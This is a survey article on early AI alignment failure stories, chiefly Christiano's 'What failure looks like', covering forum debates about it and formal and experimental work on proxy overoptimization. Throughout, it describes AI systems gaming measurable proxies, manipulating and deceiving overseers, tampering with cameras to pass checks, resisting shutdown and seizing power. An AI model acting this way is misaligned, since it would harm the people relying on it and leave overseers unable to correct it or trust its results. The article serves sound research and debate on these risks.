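# Early AI failure stories about many systems pursuing measurable goals

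## Background: one overseer, many systems and the charge of neglect

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. From 2019 on, several alignment researchers published short accounts of how advanced AI could go badly wrong without any single machine seizing power. In these stories, companies and governments hand their work to many separate AI systems. The systems pursue targets that are easy to measure, the targets drift away from what people wanted, and people gradually lose control over events. Paul Christiano wrote the earliest of them, *What failure looks like* (2019), while working on alignment at OpenAI. He wanted to give a more realistic picture than the one most people had in mind, but he did not offer it as a forecast, writing that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely".

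### One system taking over, or many systems in wide use

Christiano wanted to replace a picture centered on one very capable machine. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off every threat to its supremacy. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom thought a breakthrough in AI could plausibly lead to a singleton by giving one agency a decisive lead, which it could then use to stop others from catching up.

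Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made such a lead central to the case for worrying about AI. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Adamczewski found that this case depends on a discontinuity, a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Only a jump would put one system so far ahead of its rivals that it could dominate the world, a position Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A jump would also rule out solving the alignment problem by trial and error, and it makes a "treacherous turn" likely, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. If progress is gradual, weaker systems should try the same deception earlier and get caught.

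Christiano doubted the single-winner scenario well before 2019. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group's discussion of the book's treatment of decisive advantage. The group considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano commented that even this gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that a very fast and surprising change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but short of that, he did not see "much reason to think of AI as exceptional".

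The alternative is a world in which many organizations improve AI at roughly the same pace. Kokotajlo (2019) summarized this view to dispute it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In his summary, growth resembles the Industrial Revolution, with trade and stolen technology keeping competitors close together and coalitions forming against the leader. He noted that proponents of this view often cite Christiano.

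Christiano and Grace argue that gradual progress does not remove the danger. As Adamczewski reports their argument, human values will eventually fade from prominence unless someone solves the alignment problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy. The argument depends on the gap between AI systems and people, and hardly on the gap between the best AI and the second best.

A multipolar world has several powerful actors or AI systems, none of them dominant. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the term as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over. The number of programs does not determine whether a world is multipolar. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) summarizes a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who restate the older picture for current AI, in which a machine almost instantly makes many copies of itself,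 all coordinated toward one goal. For strategic purposes, these copies are one agent. Conversely, Bostrom pointed out that a singleton could contain countless agents with separate goals, much as a liberal democracy does.

### Prosaic alignment and intent alignment

In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should plan for what he called "prosaic" AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of what people do. It would be prosaic if developers built it by scaling up and refining machine learning, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program by trial and error until it scores well on some measure. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning advanced AI built this way.

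One of Christiano's reasons was that researchers could start at once on making existing methods safe. He also put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI above 10 percent, and higher if powerful AI came soon, when early alignment work would matter most. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, believed that nobody could align such a system. Christiano replied that strong evidence for this would itself be valuable, because the world would then know that it had to rely on coordination to avoid catastrophe.

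Christiano's 2016 example already involved many systems. In it, a developer uses reinforcement learning, which is machine learning driven by rewards, to run an automated company for maximum profit. At first the company makes cheaper widgets. As the technology improves, such companies also sway government policy and extort other actors, until they are stronger than their shareholders and the police. Everyone might agree to use only weaker systems that people can control, but any one actor could then gain by breaking the agreement. Christiano was therefore thinking about competition from the start, although the research task he drew from the example was to find a way to train a system to serve its owners.

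Christiano defined that task in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a post from April 7, 2018. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Alignment researchers now call this intent alignment, to separate it from broader uses of the word. The definition concerns motives rather than competence, so an aligned AI may still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or make a moral mistake. For example, an assistant who believes that H likes apples and buys some is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and defended its narrowness by arguing that the problems it leaves out were less urgent and probably needed different techniques.

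The definition describes one AI and one operator. This suits how developers train AI systems, since somebody has to judge whether a system's behavior is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. The overseer is the person who makes the judgments used to train and check the system, alone or with help from other AI systems. The definition allows for a million such pairs, but it covers only what happens inside each pair, so every system could meet it while the operators ruin one another.

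### Proxies and the ways training can miss

Operators can seldom measure directly what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, a police department that wants less crime might track the number of crimes reported. If 1,000 crimes happen in a year and victims report 600 of them, the department can bring the figure down to 300 by halving crime, or by making reporting so slow and unpleasant that half of the victims who would have reported give up. The second method may well be cheaper.

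Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes this in terms of optimization, which can break the relationship between a proxy and the underlying goal. The law applies even to well-chosen proxies. Reported crime, for example, may follow actual crime quite closely as long as nobody is trying hard to change the figure. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, and trial and error alone cannot distinguish those that prevent crime from those that hide it. This is why the failure stories emphasize easy-to-measure goals, meaning goals whose success shows up quickly in data.

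Alignment researchers divide the task of training into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want. A policing system that developers reward for fewer reports has an outer alignment problem, because it can score perfectly while plenty of crime continues. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues the training objective. This can fail even when the objective is flawless, because training selects for behavior that scores well, whatever the system is aiming at. Christiano's 2018 post gives the example of evolution, which optimized humans for reproductive fitness without making them try to maximize it. Großmann similarly distinguishes a misspecified target from "goal misgeneralization", in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In practice it can be hard to tell which has happened. *What failure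 looks like* concedes that there is no clear distinction between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

### Structural risk

Outer and inner alignment both locate the fault in a trained system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought policy analysts made a similar choice when they sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses the technology for unethical ends. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to one engineer or wrongdoer who should have acted differently.

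Structural risk comes from how actors and systems are arranged and the incentives this creates. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and one prominent interpretation holds that this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the trains ran as intended and still contributed to the disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Changing one actor's behavior would leave the risk about the same.

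Structural pressures can also cause what looks like an accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. At the time, the self-driving unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

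Incentives play a part in nearly everything, so the term "structural risk" can be applied to almost any risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk and warns against asking what share of AI risk is "structural". It describes two of Christiano's stories as risks with structural causes, because capable people without ill will hand over control to remain economically and militarily competitive. That description is fair, but it does not settle whether better alignment would have saved them. Settling that requires a stricter test, namely whether the harm would remain if each system did what its operator wanted.

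The answer is yes for the railways. The answer for the police department depends on who the operator is and what they want. If the operator wants less crime, a system that did what she wanted would not drive victims away, so the harm would disappear. If the operator is a chief whose promotion depends on the crime figure, a perfectly obedient system might suppress reports even more efficiently. The test also assumes more than intent alignment does, since an aligned assistant can still buy the wrong fruit by mistake.

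### The charge and an apparent counterexample

Critics say alignment research inherited the picture of one powerful agent and focused on making that agent safe. They argue that it therefore neglected failures that arise among many systems and operators, including some that would occur even if every system were aligned.

Critics have argued with growing confidence that AI safety research neglects interactions among many systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the vast majority of this research has dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human implicitly in the background. They add that aligned agents can still come into conflict when the people they serve have diverging interests. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), say much the same of most current methods, from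 human feedback to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Großmann extends the complaint to groups, arguing that aligned systems can form a harmful collective and that an aligned collective can still do damage once it interacts with human institutions and changing incentives.

These judgments come from people arguing for a different agenda, and Hammond and colleagues support theirs with seven examples, not a count of the literature. They also acknowledge that the neglect was understandable, because groups of advanced AI agents were rare and the simpler problem of making one system safe was far from solved.

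One of the critics' seven examples is a 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Within a year of it, Christiano had published a story in which the trouble comes from AI systems spread across a whole society. He worked in the field the critics have in mind, and Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, notes that he had gone on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. It would be odd for a leading figure in the field to write about many systems if the field could think only about a single agent.

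This leaves two questions. Do the stories amount to a model of structural, many-system failure, or do they describe the failure of one system many times over? And if their authors did have many systems in view, why did their research still center on one overseer training one AI? The main stories, in order of publication, are these:

- **March 2019:** Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in two parts, one about measurable goals and one about systems that seek influence.
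- **March 2021:** *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which includes the story of the Production Web, an economy of automated companies.
- **April 2021:** Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which overseers go on seeing good results while the world slips out of their control.
- **January 2025:** *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose their influence even though no system need be misaligned.

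## "What failure looks like", Part I: society gets what it can measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, which Christiano posted on March 17, 2019, AI systems do well at the tasks people set them. Profits rise, complaints fall and people get richer for a while, but they have less and less say over where society is heading. Christiano called this part "You get what you measure" and described the outcome as a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He wrote that the post's two parts cover the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", but he gave no probability of that failure.

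### From trial and error to lost control

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behavior and search for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Both methods improve with practice because success is quick and easy to observe. Now suppose the campaigner wants to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error cannot do this, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. The campaigner has to understand why a piece of advice should lead to a good outcome, and needs that understanding even to learn from the data that comes in.

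Christiano gives other examples. It is easier to make people feel less uncertain than to increase their knowledge, and easier to raise their wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try many strategies, which helps much less when the results can't be measured. It also strengthens institutions' existing tendency to favor measurable goals.

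People now steer society largely by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects this kind of reasoning to lose influence relative to reasoning improved through trial and error. People could reason as well as they do today, or better, and still have less effect on what happens.

He gives four examples of the result. Corporations pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers, and eventually earn most of it by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors try to use their gains to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have done so. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Legislatures pass laws that seem to address real problems while making the public less able to perceive them.

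Christiano's police example is only two sentences long, but an invented city can illustrate his later steps. Its police department starts using an AI system to reduce complaints and raise the share of residents who say they feel safe. At first the system sends officers where residents need them. Later it starts burying bad news and intimidating complainants because that is easier. A newspaper finds out, and the city responds as Christiano expects, by improving the proxy and adding restrictions. It starts counting hospital admissions for assault and forbids the department to contact people who complain. These changes work for a while.

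Eventually the department's methods become too complicated for officials to follow, so the city hands the patching to a second AI system, which proposes new measures and new rules. Officials cannot judge these proposals directly either. They go by results, such as public confidence in the police over the next five years, so the city has only replaced one measurable target with another that takes longer to check. When the council tries to withdraw both systems, it risks lowering the safety figures. Insurers, property companies and election campaigns have their own systems whose scores depend on those figures, and each system acts to protect its score. Reform now faces what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

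People may never agree on a moment when things went wrong. Many sense a problem and push for reform, but without a clear direction. Intellectuals disagree about whether the situation is bad, because the systems' goals do not look clearly worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Looking prosperous is also one of the systems' goals.

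Only some of these steps depend on there being many AI systems.

| Step | Would one AI system be enough? |
|---|---|
| Trial and error favors measurable goals | Yes. This holds for a single system in training, and for people. |
| Machine learning widens the gap | Yes. |
| Human reasoning loses its hold on society's course | Only if that system's influence reaches across society. Otherwise it takes many systems in wide use. |
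| People patch the proxies | Yes. One department with one system can do this. |
| Patching becomes automated and follows a proxy too | Nearly. It takes a second system, or a second round of training. |
| Systems combine to oppose reform | No, although one powerful system could also resist. |
| Countries that slow down fall behind | No. It takes rival countries, each with at least one system. |

Christiano did not treat the number of systems as essential. If AI improved very fast, organizations would have little time to deploy it widely, but he thought the basic problems would be the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". On that view, the gap between a measure and what people want causes the failure, and widespread use determines where it happens and how gradual it looks.

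His four institutions do not fit the condition about intent alignment equally well. Advisers that deceive an investor are not trying to do what the investor wants, so solving intent alignment would remove that example. But it might not stop a company from capturing regulators, because the owners, like the ambitious police chief, may care only about the figures. Clarke (2020) also suggests, in a footnote to *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, that Part I could happen even with intent alignment solved, but leaves the possibility for another time.

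### Whether people could keep up with the patching

Donald Hobson, commenting on *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong, thought that with many AI systems in use, people would see plenty of early failures and grow wary. Hobson expected the result to be no less aligned than modern capitalism. One example was a system that runs a city's traffic lights and learns to make drivers go in circles so that they do not count as part of a jam. Because it learns only by trying things, it would have to cause several public outcries before it found a trick that nobody noticed. The same would be true of a crime-reduction system that lengthens the forms for reporting a crime. The argument works for systems that know only what trial and error in their own job has taught them, but a system that understood how auditors think might avoid the outcries altogether.

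In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the last step, where systems combine to block reform. Ngo saw no good reason why millions of systems with simple goals would push in the same direction, and thought their efforts might mostly cancel out. Governments already regulate finance and healthcare heavily to prevent much smaller harms, and the largest technology companies have enough cash that competition need not force them into reckless choices.

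Christiano replied in the comments that he was not assuming fiercer competition. Organizations with easily measured goals tend to succeed, so they come to control a growing share of resources, and AI makes those goals even easier to pursue. Ngo objected that a firm chasing revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one chasing sustainable growth. Christiano answered that making money and surviving over the long term are also easy to measure. His argument explains why more resources would go toward measurable goals, but it does not show that the systems pursuing them would act together. They may not need to agree on much to do so. In the invented city, all the systems lose if the safety figures fall, but how often interests would coincide like this is a guess.

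### Whether the problem is new

Tobias Baumann, also commenting on *What failure looks like*, asked why powerful AI would make matters worse when people and organizations already optimize what is easy to measure. He saw the bias toward measurable goals as a limitation of current machine learning that a generally intelligent system should be able to overcome. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, or doing whatever a model predicts will work. He agreed that advanced AI need not have the bias and said he was describing what was most likely to go wrong. He added that overcoming the bias would, in a real sense, require "solving alignment". The two differed mainly over whether the ability to pursue vague goals comes with general intelligence or needs separate work.

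Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised the more hopeful possibility that human values combine easy-to-measure goals with a complex model of the world. If so, a set of proxies could represent those values, though Kulveit did not claim to know whether this was the case.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Part I might describe the present. He thought machine learning had already made an old problem much worse, and that civilization had little ability left to achieve anything people cannot measure quickly. Christiano did not reply, but he had partly agreed in the post, where he expects machine learning to amplify tendencies institutions already have. If Mowshowitz is right, the story is less novel but has more evidence for it.

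Others saw too little of the problem around them to be convinced. Pace (2020), in *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, a summary of the post and its comments, credits Grue_Slinky with asking what we can learn from earlier technology. Grue_Slinky's example was George Dantzig, a mathematician who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of solving a large class of optimization problems. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and in the end he went back to common sense. Grue_Slinky took this as typical of how people try a new method everywhere, notice where it fails and stop using it there, usually without much harm.

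Readers replied that Dantzig could ignore the computer's advice, while the systems in Part I act with some autonomy. One reader thought the story applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, a situation with little historical precedent. That is a fair reading of Part I, but it makes the story hard to test in advance, because decades of harmless automation would be only weak evidence against it.

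Grue_Slinky also observed that by the end of 2019 companies had deployed a lot of machine learning without any clear sign of Part I. Readers pointed to social media feeds that maximize clicks and to biased algorithms, since nobody can measure fairness directly. Neither example is strong evidence of Part I. When Clarke used biased policing algorithms to make a similar point, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked whether people might, on reflection, prefer those algorithms if the alternative was more crime, higher costs and human bias. Experiments on optimizing proxies test the mechanism more directly.

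Grue_Slinky still objected that machine learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for huge datasets and its trouble with cause and effect, and asked why measurement should be singled out. A reader answered that deep learning would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time, and that learning to do what people mean was the part most likely to fail.

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that Christiano's fear does not fit the large literature on agency failures, which occur when people hire someone to act for them and get less than they wanted. Christiano himself likens the early stages of the Part I scenario to such problems in human institutions. But economists' models rarely include agents who are smarter than their employers, so the lack of catastrophes in that literature is only weak evidence against one caused by AI.

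### Stronger human reasoning, and what the systems learn

Shah somewhat expected people to solve the problems of Part I by default, because they could use AI systems to reason better as the systems improved. Christiano was already promoting this approach. He did not reply to Shah's comment in 2019, but Ngo raised the same point two years later. Ngo noted that Google's search engine mainly optimizes measurable things and still gives people far better access to information than they had before.

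Christiano agreed that people could benefit enormously, but he was concerned about their share of influence over the future. Human reasoning is now almost the only thing that steers it, and once automated reasoning does too, the human share falls even if people become wiser. Ngo said that someone could have made the same complaint centuries ago about machines overtaking muscle power. Christiano answered that physical power does not favor some long-term goals over others, whereas automated reasoning might.

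Which goals are favored depends on what the systems learn in training, and Christiano had to correct a common misreading on this point. Ngo had read Part I as being about narrow tools without goals of their own, and Christiano replied that he had not meant to make any such distinction. A reader passed the correction on in a comment under Pace's summary. In both parts of the post, the systems understand the world in detail and adapt their behavior to reach their goals. The developers are the ones working by trial and error, because they choose systems by their results without knowing how the systems work. In Part I, a system learns to produce high scores, or to do whatever looks good to the people scoring it, while in Part II it learns to seek influence.

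This weakens Hobson's argument, since a system with a detailed understanding of the world could work out what would alarm people without provoking them first. It also makes Part I less distinctive. According to the same comment, the story is a more nuanced version of the older case for AI takeover that makes failure plausible even when progress is slow.

Ngo then distinguished feedback that is quick and easy enough to collect for training from the slower checks people use to judge a deployed system. For example, developers might train a policing system on a week of results at a time, while thousands of researchers study its effects for years. Ngo saw little reason for a system to learn to fool checks it had never trained on, and thought it would more naturally learn to follow instructions.

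Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be smaller, because developers would also work to make their systems do well on the slower checks. He regarded good results over a week and good results over a year as the same kind of goal, and what people really want as a completely different one. He conceded that his post had glossed over this point. He said he usually argued to pessimists that developers who really tried had at least a 25 or 50 percent chance of getting a system that generalizes well, and to optimists that the chance was at most 50 or 75 percent. By this stage he and Ngo were arguing about what a single system learns from its overseers, and the number of systems hardly mattered to the argument.

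### Other risks and the robot armies

Christiano credits Wei Dai with the contrast between persuading people and helping them find out what is true. Dai worried that readers of *What failure looks like* would take one vivid story for the main risk, or the only one, and listed other risks. AI-driven propaganda might make everyone effectively insane, or groups of people might settle space and build terrible utopias with the help of their AIs. AI-run companies might also merge, because AIs do not have the difficulty coordinating that people have, until a single AI controls a country's whole economy and turns on humanity.

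Christiano thought the merging companies would make his own scenario worse, and that the propaganda and bad utopias were problems separate from intent alignment. Dai thought this was almost backwards, since mass propaganda looks like an extreme case of getting what one can measure. Dai had also missed the condition about intent alignment at first, partly because of a formatting error, and had read the post as an account of AI risk in general.

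Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that the post misled readers about how the story ends. Once every effective army is robotic, AI systems in conflict with people would control or build forces that people could not defeat. Yet a Vox article by Dylan Matthews had concluded that Part I envisions human irrelevance, but not exactly extinction.

Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to Part II. In Part I he did not consider them a short-term concern, because he thought developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people, for example by rewarding actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. Shulman quoted Christiano's earlier warning that an AI could pass such a test by tampering with the cameras. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering would leave hints that a weaker AI could spot,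 so this kind of failure would come late. He also thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected a near miss, in which they had at least prevented the most blatant harms for a time.

Christiano conceded that "Part I is misleading" about how long the period lasts. It covers the last moments when people could still have changed the outcome, which might seem brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, he was not sure anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He wrote that the most misleading part was the last sentence of Part I, in which people spread through the stars with their values as one force among many. He expected a robot takeover soon after things went badly wrong, perhaps about a year later, so the "slow-rolling" catastrophe could be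 quite fast by ordinary standards.

Shulman doubted that the intermediate world was stable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do this would lose nearly everything. Shulman allowed that the outcome could differ between countries, with AI systems taking over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI systems remain under human control.

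### Why the loss might be permanent

A society that has drifted off course can sometimes return, and Christiano's post gives few reasons why this one could not. Clarke, who spent about 70 hours on the question, mostly during a summer research fellowship, proposed five mechanisms:

- Organizations that give up AI fall behind in the short term. A police chief who abandons a predictive algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose the job.
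- People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- Good figures make it easy to argue that all is well, while critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
- People stop learning the skills they would need to replace the systems, until giving up AI is as hard as giving up electricity.
- The systems resist, either by manipulating people or by opposing attempts to shut them down, because a shutdown would lower their scores.

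Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, though tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with tribes that had them. But the British could use the land they bought to bring in more settlers, and once established they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Shah thought the analogy fitted surprisingly well. Competition among the tribes sped up the loss, as competition does in Part I, but the Māori also faced people with aims of their own. Clarke considered such precedents far from decisive.

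Policing is a milder case. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' pay and promotion. Clarke, relying on a podcast, reports that in one year New York's recorded crime was down 80 percent, while officers put the real fall at about 40 percent. The manipulation was eventually discovered, but Clarke feared that manipulation would be harder to catch in AI systems because their workings are difficult to interpret. Shah replied that AI systems are easier to interpret than human brains, so oversight might suffer only where one system replaced an entire institution.

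It is also unclear how bad the resulting world would be. In Pace's summary, crime continues and people's lives are miserable while the figures look good, which is bleaker than Christiano's account of people getting richer. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world that is better than today's but in which people control only a small part of the resources they could have had. Clarke thought Christiano meant something like the better world, but did not see why it was the most likely.

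A system's ability to resist correction depends on how broadly it can plan. Clarke imagines a police AI with limited resources that minimizes complaints before the end of each day. It might give better protection to people who do not complain, but it would not run a long advertising campaign against complaining. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into replacing it. In a comment on Clarke's post, Vanessa Kosoy expected competition to push developers toward general systems, because long-term planning brings large economic and military returns.

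Short-term incentives, lobbying and ambiguity can delay a correction for a long time, but Clarke relied on dependency and resistance to explain why it might never come, and Shah also gave those two the most weight. Christiano later went further, writing in a remark that a reader copied into the comments on *What failure looks like* that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". Competition and weak institutions may explain how the problem starts, but in his view it becomes permanent mainly because the systems hold on to power.

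## Models and experiments on optimizing a proxy

Part I of *What failure looks like* depends on the claim that optimizing hard for a measure eventually harms what the measure stands for. It also assumes that AI will improve faster at goals people can measure than at goals they can't. Researchers have since examined both ideas with mathematical models and experiments on language models. They have found fairly strong evidence of harm where certain conditions hold, but the evidence on the pace of progress is newer and thinner.

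### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a powerful machine an incomplete goal. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. The person's utility U rises with each attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. Because C also rises with each attribute, increasing one eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

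The machine receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. It then changes the world step by step, within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, because if one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

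Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. In this example, the eventual loss occurs whichever two of the four attributes the designers include.

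The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works with an even smaller case that has two attributes, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best affordable state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose a planner starts with both at 3 and maximizes happiness alone. One possible path is this:

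| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with some resources unused | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Planner spends the unused resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Planner cuts beauty to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Planner cuts beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Beauty reaches its floor | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The planner does some good while there are unused resources. After that, each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty, and the last unit of beauty given up adds only 0.08 to happiness. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would reach only 4.32, and true utility would be −5.68. With no floor on beauty, true utility would fall without limit.

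Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states when losses can grow like this. For every level of utility, the states that reach it and that the available resources allow, ignoring the floors, must form a closed and bounded set. This condition, called compactness, roughly means that no attribute can keep falling forever while gains elsewhere make up for it. They prove that it holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

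Neth gives a case where the condition fails and the proxy does no harm. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the planner maximizes y. Each unit of y replaces one unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so true utility keeps rising as the planner trades x for y.

### What the theorem assumes

Neth considers compactness too weak in one respect. If the planner starts with happiness and beauty both at 2, true utility begins at 4 and ends at 4.25, so the world ends up slightly better off even though the planner ignores beauty. Compactness still holds, but the floor prevents a disaster. The theorem describes how bad things would get if floors were low, which may not be true in a given case.

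Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth maps x + y into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The planner still ends up in the same corner with no beauty, but compactness fails, so the theorem no longer covers what looks like the same mistake.

As a replacement, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy must then make things worse than they are now. The planner who starts at 3 and 3 meets the condition, because a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, which is less than 6, but the planner who starts at 2 and 2 does not. This condition makes it easier to argue about real cases. For a police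 department, the question would be whether a city where nobody can report a crime honestly could ever be better than the present one, however safe its residents felt.

A count of complaints correlates with attributes the city cares about, but nobody values the count for its own sake. Neth extends the model to such proxies. A harder limitation is that all these results concern the long run and give no rate of decline, so an institution might benefit from a proxy for decades before the losses begin. The model also leaves out strategic interaction, such as rivals responding to one another.

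People can change a proxy when it starts to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under their assumptions, a person who keeps updating the proxy can reach the best feasible state. At each point, the proxy has to track the attributes whose changes matter most and least to true utility. Neth replies that this requires measuring what people use a proxy to avoid measuring. He makes a more modest suggestion, which is to stop whenever things get worse, build a better proxy and start again. People would only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but in Part I they gradually lose that knowledge.

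In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) relate the danger to a system's ability. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective might make the world uninhabitable. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

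They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's ability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. A single system can produce this pattern of early benefits and later harm, which resembles the planner's path.

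### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimize a language model against its scores. The reward model is a proxy for the overseer's judgment. Checking it against people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels.

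They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far either method had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how much the optimized model's answers differ from the original model's. They defined distance d as its square root. The gold reward R, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these curves:

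- **Best-of-n sampling:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β determines how quickly overoptimization reduces it. For best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve is R = d − 0.1d². Its slope is 1 − 0.2d, so true reward peaks at a distance of 5, where it equals 2.5. At a distance of 10 it is back to zero, and any further optimization leaves the answers worse than at the start. With the reinforcement learning formula, true reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, whatever the coefficients.

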